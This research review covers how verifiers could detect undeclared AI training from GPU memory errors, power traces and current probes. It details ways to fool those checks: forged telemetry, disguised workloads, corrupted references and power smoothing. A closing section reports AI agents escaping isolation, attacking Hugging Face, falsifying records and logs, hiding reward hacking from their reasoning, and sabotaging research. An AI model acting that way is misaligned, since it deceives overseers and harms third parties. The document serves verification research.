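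Published error rates vary widely between types of memory. *RangeGuard* compares 100,000 ByteDance servers, which had 0.07 errors per ordinary memory device per month, with 15,000 Huawei AI accelerators, which had 35 per HBM device. However, according to the paper, the platforms and workloads differed, and one permanent fault can produce errors more often in HBM because the chip reads HBM at a higher rate.

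Heavier use of a GPU with a faulty row may produce more errors because programs read the row more often, which explains part of the link between errors and load. The same use may produce no errors on a GPU without a fault, so a lightly used chip with one defect can have a longer error log than a healthy one that has trained models for a year.

The error count also depends on how people respond to errors and how GPUs log them. Cui and colleagues found one memory error that persisted for 17 days because no monitoring had prompted a reset. GPUs also often logged the same error many times, so they merged identical messages that came within five seconds of each other. A verifier who counted every line in the log would get a much higher number.

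Newer chips can have more errors than older ones. In a later version of the study, covering 11.7 million GPU-hours, Cui and colleagues found that memory errors occurred on average 3.2 times as often on an H100 as on an A100. They also concluded that the H100's recovery features were insufficient for its larger memory. The H100s were younger and, in the earlier data, were busy only 20% of the time on average, compared with about 51% for the A100s. A verifier who assumed that more errors meant more past use would probably have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

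The largest recent comparison, *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025), covers 10,693 A100s in three supercomputers and 67.77 million GPU-hours. That is an average of about 6,300 hours per chip, or less than nine months. Such a study can compare error rates between machines, but a verifier would need a curve linking memory errors to a GPU's age with load and temperature held constant, and no public study appears to provide one.

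Serious errors are also too rare to be much use in judging a single chip. Meta attributed 72 interruptions of the Llama 3 run to uncorrectable memory errors, or one every 18 hours across the cluster. With 16,384 GPUs, that is one error per roughly 295,000 GPU-hours, or about 34 years for a single GPU. More than 99% of the chips caused none of these interruptions in 54 days of frontier training, so a clean error record is no evidence that a chip was idle.

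Error counts from a whole cluster vary proportionally less by chance. If errors occur independently, a count of 72 has a statistical uncertainty of about 12%. If the log included only half the GPU-hours actually used, a verifier who knew the normal error rate would expect 36 errors, and 72 would be well outside the usual variation. But the verifier would need a rate measured on the same GPU model under similar conditions, and would have to rely on errors recorded by the operator's own machines. Even then, the excess would point only to more hours of use, not to training in particular, because inference uses the same memory.

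## How the evidence could be faked or masked

In most of the experiments so far, nobody was trying to mislead the verifier. An operator with a false log would be, and it controls almost everything except the verifier's own instruments. Published work describes five things it could attack:

- **The reading.** The operator sends invented telemetry, or replays telemetry from an earlier, permitted job.
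- **The workload.** The operator changes how training runs so that its signal looks like something else.
- **The reference.** The operator runs undeclared work while the verifier is recording what declared work looks like.
- **The power path.** Batteries or similar equipment between the chips and the meter smooth out the pattern that the verifier is looking for.
- **The hardware record.** Someone resets a counter or replaces a part, so that a device seems less used than it is.

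Researchers have tested disguised workloads far more than the other four.

### Forged and replayed readings

Forged telemetry needs only convincing numbers, while a disguised training run still has to produce a convincing signal on a real chip. Monfared and colleagues write that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on today's GPUs, and that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log.

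The usual defense against faked readings is signed telemetry, and Nvidia's chips already contain some of what it needs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) studies the security of Nvidia's confidential computing, a mode meant to protect a customer's data from the machine's owner. It explains that each GPU holds a secret fused into the silicon. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its own firmware to make a signing key, then signs a report identifying its firmware and driver. A chain of five certificates lets the recipient check that the report came from a genuine Nvidia GPU.

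The report identifies the chip's low-level software but not the work the chip is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts governance proposals by feasibility, considers the H100's version the most relevant one today because it sits on the AI chip itself, but concludes that proving which workload ran needs more research before regulators could rely on it. Monfared and colleagues are more pessimistic. They point out that Nvidia's design does not try to stop advanced physical attacks, and that other researchers have broken such protections in practice at low cost. Physical attacks are a bigger problem for a verifier than for most cloud customers, because the suspect has the chip in its own building.

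Rahman and Tajdari's results on disguised training all assume that the operator cannot alter or replay the readings. They also assume that the classifier is protected, since an operator could otherwise replace it with a version that labels everything as inference.

Off-chip sensors avoid the problem of forged telemetry, but someone could tamper with the sensors themselves. The proposed solution is a tamper-evident meter, which shows signs of any interference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* assumes such a meter, and Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator cannot forge the power trace. Neither paper tests how a real meter would perform over months in a building the operator runs.

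### Training disguised as other work

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises that exploited the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier on them. They produced 20 families of disguise. Some changed how hard the chip worked, others imitated different kinds of program, and a few spread the training over several chips.

New disguises often worked at first. In the second round, a classifier trained only on undisguised work detected between 0% and 91% of the hidden training, depending on the disguise. After retraining on those disguises, it detected all the hidden training. A real verifier would also meet disguises it had never seen, so Rahman and Tajdari left each family of disguises out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on that family. Its accuracy averaged 95.2% when the operator could not see inside the classifier.

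In the last round, the operator could study the classifier's internals and used them to design disguises that hid up to 94% of the training from that version. A classifier retrained on the other disguises, but not the one being tested, detected between 43% and 87%. Rahman and Tajdari compare the operator's access to that of a developer who infiltrates the regulator and steals its classifier. A verifier would therefore want to keep its classifier secret, which may be difficult if a treaty requires both sides to approve the monitoring equipment.

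Training on several chips was harder to hide. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, partly because the chips exchange data in a recognisable pattern. This helps verifiers because large training runs need many chips, although none of the tests used more than eight.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises with their current probe. They ran every disguise ten times on each of their 17 language models, making 680 recordings. The table shows how much of the disguised training their classifier recognised. The ranges reflect differences between models.

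| What the classifier had learned from | Three of the disguises | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised work only | 74–100% | 30–74% |
| The other three disguises as well | At least 99% | 48–88% |
| The other three disguises, plus an added rule | Not needed | At least 98% |

The hardest disguise to detect hid low-rank adaptation, whose weight update is so brief that it hardly affects statistics calculated over a whole five-second recording. The added rule therefore checks for the update itself, which appears as a short dip in the current. Gargiulo and Kulp tuned the rule to raise no false alarms on their honest recordings, but it raised a few when they tuned it on some of those recordings and tested it on the rest. They also designed the rule after seeing this disguise, so the 98% does not predict how well the method would work against a new one.

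Unfamiliar disguises were harder for the classifier to handle than unfamiliar models. A classifier trained on all four disguises, but not on the model under test, still recognised 86% to 100% of cases using the hardest disguise.

Disguised training ran 28% to 69% slower than ordinary full fine-tuning on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. The same training would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long on the same chips. For three of the four disguises, the slowdown was smallest on the largest model. That model also has a different internal design, so it is unclear whether disguises generally slow larger models less.

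Kimpson tested his signature check against five kinds of disguise, and it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in each. He then ran it continuously on a day of recordings with 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference. The episodes lasted from about five seconds to four minutes. The check found all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, though Kimpson counts as found 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on.

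The result did not depend on a lucky choice of threshold. The check still found every episode when Kimpson varied the share of declared windows allowed to exceed the threshold from 1% to 10%. The margin was thin, however. The best-hidden run's lowest score was 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. The threshold rose as high as 0.641 when he resampled the calibration recordings to see how far chance could move it.

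A classifier that Kimpson fitted on the same chip did almost as well, though for one kind of disguise it caught only 76% of the windows in its weakest run. A classifier built to Gargiulo and Kulp's design, fitted to separate recordings from the same chip, caught 0.6% of the best-hidden run. Kimpson cautions that the two sets of recordings differ too much to rank the methods fairly.

Kimpson also fixed his disguises in advance. An operator who adjusted its disguise to the signature check might do better, but nobody has tested that yet. He also did not include the disguised low-rank adaptation that had caused the most trouble in both earlier studies.

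None of this stops an operator from hiding the amount of computation rather than the kind, as the matched-energy runs on the A100 showed.

### Disguised training in a building's power

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulates a better-informed operator, one that knows the detector, its threshold and the type of meter. The researchers tried eight disguises at 46 strengths in total. Most of the disguises disturb or weaken the regular cycle that the tracker follows. The tracker detected at least 95% of the five-minute recordings in 43 of the 46 cases. Simpler tests that look for a peak at one fixed frequency did much worse. Seven of the eight disguises hid a large share of the training from them, and one hid 88% without slowing the training.

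Varying how much work the chips do between weight updates was the only disguise that hid most recordings from the tracker. Its strongest form hid 73% of them.

A large training run lasts for weeks, though, so the verifier can combine many recordings. The researchers first compare each five-minute score with the scores of 5,000 simulated recordings of a data centre whose main job is inference. If k of those score at least as high, then:

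p = (k + 1)/5,001

e = 1/(2√p)

The verifier multiplies the values of e as they come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A middling score has a p of about 0.5 and an e of about 0.7, so it shrinks the product. A score in the top 1% has an e of 5, and five in a row would raise the alarm. A score above all 5,000 has an e of about 35, so two would be enough.

At an honest data centre, e averages no more than 1. If the recordings are also independent, the chance that the test ever raises a false alarm is at most one in 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the test raised three false alarms.

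The researchers applied this test to 200 day-long runs under each of two forms of the disguise:

| | Form that hides most | Other form |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute recordings hidden | 73% | 55% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 75% | 100% |
| Runs caught within a day | 87% | 100% |
| Extra computation needed | 93% | 267% |

About one run in eight therefore went undetected for a whole day under the first form. In nearly all of those runs the evidence was not building up, so this test would probably never have caught them. Detection depended largely on the speed of a run's training cycle. More recordings help much less when the same run keeps being missed for the same reason than when the misses are random.

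Neither form slows the chips down. The cost is that the model learns less from each piece of text, because the disguise makes some batches very large. A standard approximation says that an update on a batch of size B makes this fraction of the progress of an ideal update:

B/(B + B_noise)

B_noise measures how much the gradients vary from one sample to the next. If the batch size B equals B_noise, the update makes half the ideal progress. A batch eight times as large takes eight times the computation but makes 89% of the ideal progress, less than twice the progress of the smaller batch.

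To measure the extra computation that hiding requires, the researchers trained a small language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens, three times for each schedule. The form that hides the most needed 93% more computation than honest training to reach the same result, or 81% more after they tuned the training settings. The other form needed 267% more, compared with the 163% predicted by the approximation. Nobody knows whether these percentages would be similar for a model thousands of times larger.

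If they do, the disguise makes other checks more useful, because an operator that needs 93% more computation needs nearly twice as many chip-hours and must account for those in its log too.

The researchers simulated everything except the cost measurements. They tried each disguise separately, and they acknowledge that an operator might think of others.

### Corrupting the reference

The signature check uses one set of reference recordings to fit the detector and another to set the alarm threshold. Kimpson tested what happens when either set is wrong.

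Some mistakes are easy to notice. Leaving idling out of both sets put the check in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, so the verifier would soon realise that something was missing.

Inspectors could also make the check fail by accident, with no sign that anything was wrong. In one test, the detector was trained only on decode, but the recordings used to set its alarm threshold also included idling. Idling differed from decode, so it scored high and pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The check then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work.

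An operator could also do this deliberately by training while the verifier records. Kimpson added recordings of training to each of the two sets in turn. Both times, the check began to miss hidden training, and in some tests a small amount of added recordings was enough. The check also raised fewer alarms on declared work, so it would have seemed to the verifier to be working better than before.

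Kimpson's first recommendation is that the verifier witness the recordings and ensure the operator cannot train during them. He does not say how, and the problem is partly circular, since the verifier wants the signature check precisely because it cannot easily tell when a chip is training. He compares the problem to nuclear warhead inspections that match each warhead against a template, where the hard part is showing that the template is genuine. A classifier fitted elsewhere could screen the recordings, but it might reject honest prefill, as one version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did.

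The verifier can also test the system by running a job it knows to be training and seeing whether an alarm follows. The check flagged every window of ordinary training when it used the good reference, but only 0.17% when it used the reference that mixed up decode and idling, so one such test would have exposed the fault.

Ordinary training is an easy test, however. With one of the corrupted references, the check still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training but missed the best-hidden run completely. To find out whether the signature check still works, the verifier therefore needs test cases that resemble the disguises it is worried about, even though the check doesn't need examples of disguised training to learn from. Fresh recordings of declared work are also useful, because they can reveal a workload missing from the reference.

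A verifier using the facility tracker would face a similar problem. To set the threshold, it would need power recordings from a period when it knew nobody was running a large training job, or artificial recordings derived from the readings. It could also keep a list of harmless equipment that produces a regular cycle, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* warns that an operator who knew the list could exploit it.

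### Smoothing the power before it reaches the meter

Data-centre companies have good reasons to remove the power swings that a verifier would look for. According to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026), the swings from AI training can reach hundreds of megawatts within milliseconds to seconds. Bonner (2026), in *NERC's level 3 alert puts data centres on notice*, reports that NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, has issued an urgent warning about them. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists measures that could reduce the swings, including software changes, smoothing on the GPU and energy storage in the rack. It also cites grid-connection requirements that limit how strongly a data centre's load may oscillate. A grid company may therefore require an operator to suppress the signal that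 an AI verifier needs.

Equipment that smooths power draw is already on the market. NVIDIA has built energy storage into the power supplies of its GB300 NVL72 rack system, which it says smooths the spikes from AI work and cuts peak demand on the grid by up to 30%. A smooth power trace is therefore not suspicious by itself.

Moderate smoothing does not defeat the facility tracker. In the simulations, equipment that removed half of the swing in a narrow band of frequencies lowered detection by at most two percentage points. Removing nearly all of the swing in a band where many training runs cycle reduced detection to between 45% and 63%.

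An energy store large enough to flatten the load completely would erase the pattern at the meter without slowing the training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* does not model this case. The operator would have to pay for power electronics that could handle the full swing in load, the energy lost in every cycle and the wear on the store. It would also have to control the store well, and *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* calls high-performance smoothing an open problem.

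The verifier could put a second meter between the energy store and the chips, or meter the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Both are fairly simple if the store serves a whole building or a row of racks. They are harder if the storage is inside the rack, like Nvidia's, because the meter then has to sit close to the chips, as Gargiulo and Kulp's probe did.

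Smoothing shifts the timing of a building's power draw but hardly changes the total energy it uses over a day. A verifier could still use that total, although it puts a much weaker limit on hidden computation.

### Reset counters and replaced parts

Fraudsters have already falsified hardware records for profit, as happened with the used Seagate drives. Monfared and colleagues warn that a host can reset the counters, and for GPUs this warning applies to any tally of use that the chip keeps.

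A verifier that measures a chip twice also has to know that it is the same chip both times. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes certificates that could help, since one of them uniquely identifies the device. Tee and Happel's software fingerprint could also help, if it stays stable as a chip ages.

It is unclear how hard it would be to pass off a heavily used AI chip as a lightly used one by disguising the wear in its transistors. The experiments by Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson all concern live signals, and none involved faking the ageing of an AI chip. Faked wear is also harder to test than a faked live signal, because there is no proven way to estimate a GPU's past use from its wear.

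## What a mismatch between a log and the evidence proves

If a reading does not match the log, either the chip did something the operator had not declared, or the verifier was wrong about what readings the declared work should produce. A mismatch can therefore occur when nobody has faked anything, and showing that the operator broke a rule takes further evidence.

### What an alarm means

Kimpson's signature check tests only whether a chip's current resembles the declared work. When he ran undeclared non-AI jobs, such as plain matrix multiplication, for 57 minutes, the alarm was on for 99.8% of that time. The alarm was correct because the jobs were undeclared, but none of them trained a model. Non-AI work also scored as high as training, so the score could not distinguish between them.

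A classifier trained on labelled examples from the same chip raised no alarms during those 57 minutes. A verifier could therefore use the signature check to detect a departure and a classifier to check whether it looks like training. However, some disguises fool classifiers, so a classifier's failure to recognise training would not prove that none took place.

Even real training steps do not prove that anyone trained a model. Kimpson also ran a training job that discarded every weight update, leaving the model unchanged, and the check flagged every window of it. An engineer might run such a job to test new hardware.

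A meter on a whole building has a similar limitation. The tracker in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* looks for a regular cycle like the one training produces. A scientific program that repeats a loop, or software that sends requests to a chatbot at fixed intervals, could also produce such a cycle.

If the rules also let an operator fine-tune models or train below a threshold, the tracker will detect those runs too. The verifier would then have to work out which run caused the cycle and how large that run was. That requires estimating total energy, which puts only a weak limit on hidden computation.

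### Innocent causes

Published work gives several explanations for an alarm that do not involve cheating.

| Cause | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, or the evaluation software makes a mistake | Cankaya |
| Omitted workload | Inspectors record only decode, although the operator also declared prefill and idling | Kimpson |
| Honest error or necessary change | The operator makes a mistake in the declaration, or has a good reason to depart from it | Kimpson |
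| Drift between days | The check flagged 9% of idle windows on one day and 0.1% of those from the day before | Kimpson |
| Power control | An A100's power controller produces a regular cycle whenever the load varies | *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* |

The measuring equipment can also introduce errors. Kimpson's digitiser had no filter to remove fluctuations too fast for it to record properly, and these can appear in a recording as slower fluctuations. An idle chip draws so little current that these fluctuations may have contributed up to 13 times as much variation as the signal he wanted. He did not test whether a filter would change the results.

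Power-control cycles should matter less in a large data centre. The controllers on different chips aren't synchronised, so the combined power swing they cause across N chips grows roughly as √N. Chips that train together raise and lower their power draw at the same time, so their combined swing grows as N. With 10,000 chips, the swing from the controllers would be about 100 times as large as on one chip, and the swing from training 10,000 times as large.

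### False alarms across thousands of chips

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.35 hours of idle time. At that rate, 10,000 idle GPUs would produce about 1,200 false alarms an hour (10,000 / 8.35). If an inspector needed ten minutes to examine each one, 200 inspectors would have to be working at any time. The true alarm rate could be several times higher, because Kimpson's upper limit for an idle chip is about 0.6 false alarms an hour, or about 6,000 an hour across the site.

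This estimate assumes that one GPU is typical of the rest, but nobody has tested whether the rate holds on other chips. Nobody has tested whether the alarms are independent, either. If they were, the hourly number of alarms would usually stay within about 70 of the average, and the verifier would notice a few hundred extra. But a software update or a change in cooling might set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, so a sudden increase would be weak evidence of cheating.

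The length of an alarm may help distinguish undeclared jobs from false alarms. The false alarm took up less than 0.1% of the idle time, whereas the undeclared jobs kept the monitor in alarm almost continuously. A verifier could ignore brief alarms, but that would make short bursts of training easier to hide. Some of the hidden training that Kimpson's monitor detected lasted only about five seconds.

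A verifier with one meter per building has far fewer detectors that could raise false alarms. The day-long test in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* limits the chance of a false alarm at an honest site to one in 1,000. If the verifier restarted the test every day, each honest site would have at most about one false alarm every three years on average.

That limit depends on the five-minute recordings being independent. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* warns that false alarms at a real site could be correlated, for example because the same background job runs for weeks. Outside researchers can't easily check whether they are, because data-centre companies usually keep measurements of whole facilities private.

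### Malfunction or cheating

Cankaya's worry about operators that blame a malfunction can be put as a simple calculation. Suppose an operator would gain G by cheating and lose L if the verifier found it guilty. The verifier's instruments detect the cheating with probability p. The verifier then attributes the alarm to cheating, and not to a malfunction, with probability q. The threat of detection deters a calculating operator only if:

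p × q × L > G

Suppose the loss L from being caught is five times the gain G from cheating, and the probability p that cheating raises an alarm is 95%. If the verifier always attributes the alarm correctly, the expected loss is 4.75 times the gain, so cheating is not worthwhile. The expected loss falls to 0.475 times the gain if the operator can successfully blame a malfunction nine times out of ten, which makes cheating worthwhile. It would remain worthwhile even with a perfect detector, which would raise the expected loss only to 0.5 times the gain.

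The verifier could increase q by accepting weaker proof, but it would then reach more wrongful verdicts against honest operators. If each unexplained alarm carries a 1% risk of such a verdict, an honest operator with ten unexplained alarms a year has almost a 10% chance of at least one wrongful verdict that year.

Kimpson takes a possible answer from nuclear safeguards, the system through which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks what states declare about their nuclear material. An anomaly under safeguards triggers a set procedure for finding out what happened, and doesn't necessarily mean that the state has broken its agreement. Kimpson thinks an alarm about AI computing should be treated the same way, and that the verifier should take into account how often the method normally raises false alarms.

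His other nuclear comparison, with warhead templates, suggests that inspectors should start such an inquiry by establishing that the reference is genuine and complete, because an alarm shows only a difference from that reference. This may be harder for AI than for warheads, because companies often change their models and software. Each change may require new recordings, which would give the operator another chance to corrupt them.

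Inspectors could first ask the operator to repeat the declared job on the same chip while they watch. If the alarm returns, the reference or the probe is probably at fault. If it doesn't return, the operator looks more suspicious, although a temporary fault or ordinary drift could also have caused the first alarm and then disappeared. Network records and re-execution could then provide further evidence.

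In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the operator must switch off any hardware that inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors keep checking that it stays off. As a last resort, the whole facility would shut down. A power meter is well suited to checking that chips stay off, since a disconnected chip should draw no power and the verifier needs no reference recording of it. But an innocent operator that has to switch off 1,000 chips for a week loses 168,000 chip-hours. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether such measures are technically feasible, and leave aside the legal and commercial objections.

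### When an AI system makes the false report

The published physical tests are based on the assumption that people run the hardware and decide what to hide. But AI agents can also start jobs and leave false records of their work, perhaps without their company's knowledge.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test in which an AI system has to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

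Many of the agents had tasks impossible to solve honestly, and they looked for ways to cheat. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their actions, so they worked on falsifying those records. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The investigators noticed only small trials, but they could not rule out having missed more sophisticated cases.

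The investigators worked from software records that OpenAI supplied. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, plus transcripts that each contained one agent's actions and written reasoning. This was too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The records were also missing a small fraction of the activity.

Some agents tried to alter the logs they could reach. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that this did not affect the transcripts because they did not come from those logs. This supports the main argument for off-chip sensors, that the verifier should keep its evidence where the suspect cannot alter it.

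Timing exposed one of the false entries, because the recorded command included a pause but the result came back immediately. This is the closest Greenblatt's summary comes to physical evidence, although the timing also came from a software record. He adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, but a record falsified to fool an automated scorer could mislead a human verifier just as easily.

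A company can also give a wrong account in good faith. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an internal monitoring tool flagged unusual requests to OpenAI's software, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. If, on July 17, OpenAI had reported on its agents' activities, it could have left out the attack without lying.

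An AI system can also omit things from its account without altering a record. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model (findings quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). The run put training pressure on the model's written reasoning, and Google's researchers studied how this affected reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

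During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while the frequency of words about it in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. The researchers found the omissions by comparing the model's reasoning with its solutions, much as a verifier compares a log with a power reading.

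A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that AI models secretly sabotaged research when they objected to the experiment. In one case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. The evidence again came from transcripts. The researchers treated the models' written reasoning with caution, because it may not reflect how a model reached its decision. They also checked whether changing the set-up changed the behaviour.

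None of these accounts mentions evidence from power, current or chip wear. Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Rahman and Tajdari also do not report testing physical evidence against an AI system's own account of its work.

Such a test should be easier in one respect than checking a dishonest company. An AI system with access only to software cannot touch the probe, so it fits Kimpson's threat model well. The company would be the verifier and could record the reference on its own machines.

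However, physical evidence would probably have missed most of the behaviour in these cases. An agent attacking Hugging Face and an agent doing its assigned task both generate text, so their chips would probably draw current similarly. A sabotaged training run would still look like training. A power or current probe would be more useful if an AI system started an undeclared training run or used chips that the log listed as idle.

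### What power traces can reveal

An honest operator may still object to a probe because its readings can reveal trade secrets, as the attacks using chips' magnetic emissions showed.

A slow meter on the building reveals less, but a competitor could still learn from it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* explains that the rate of the training cycle depends on the model size, the batch size, the hardware, and how the work is divided among the chips. Someone who knew some of these could estimate the others. Counting the cycles would also show how many times the operator updated the weights. A run with one update a second makes about 2.6 million in 30 days. The trace would also show when the run began and ended, and perhaps when it failed.

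The signature check sharpens this conflict because it works best if each declared job has a distinctive signature, but a distinctive signature may also reveal more about the job. Kimpson used the same small model throughout, so his recordings cannot show how easily a verifier could tell one model from another.

The two sides could limit what the verifier sees. Since the signature check needs only one score for each window, a sealed computer at the site could keep the readings and pass on only the score or the alarm. Both sides would then have to trust that computer, which is difficult between rival states.

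An alarm would also put more confidential information at risk, because the operator might have to show inspectors its logs, code or customers' data to explain it. An honest operator would face this risk with every false alarm, so it would have good reason to demand a limit on the number of inquiries.

The Hugging Face investigation shows one way to handle such secrets. OpenAI let the investigators read unredacted transcripts on its premises but could remove non-public information from the published report. It also allowed them to publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' original reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. But OpenAI had invited these investigators, and an operator may be less willing to open its records to a rival government.
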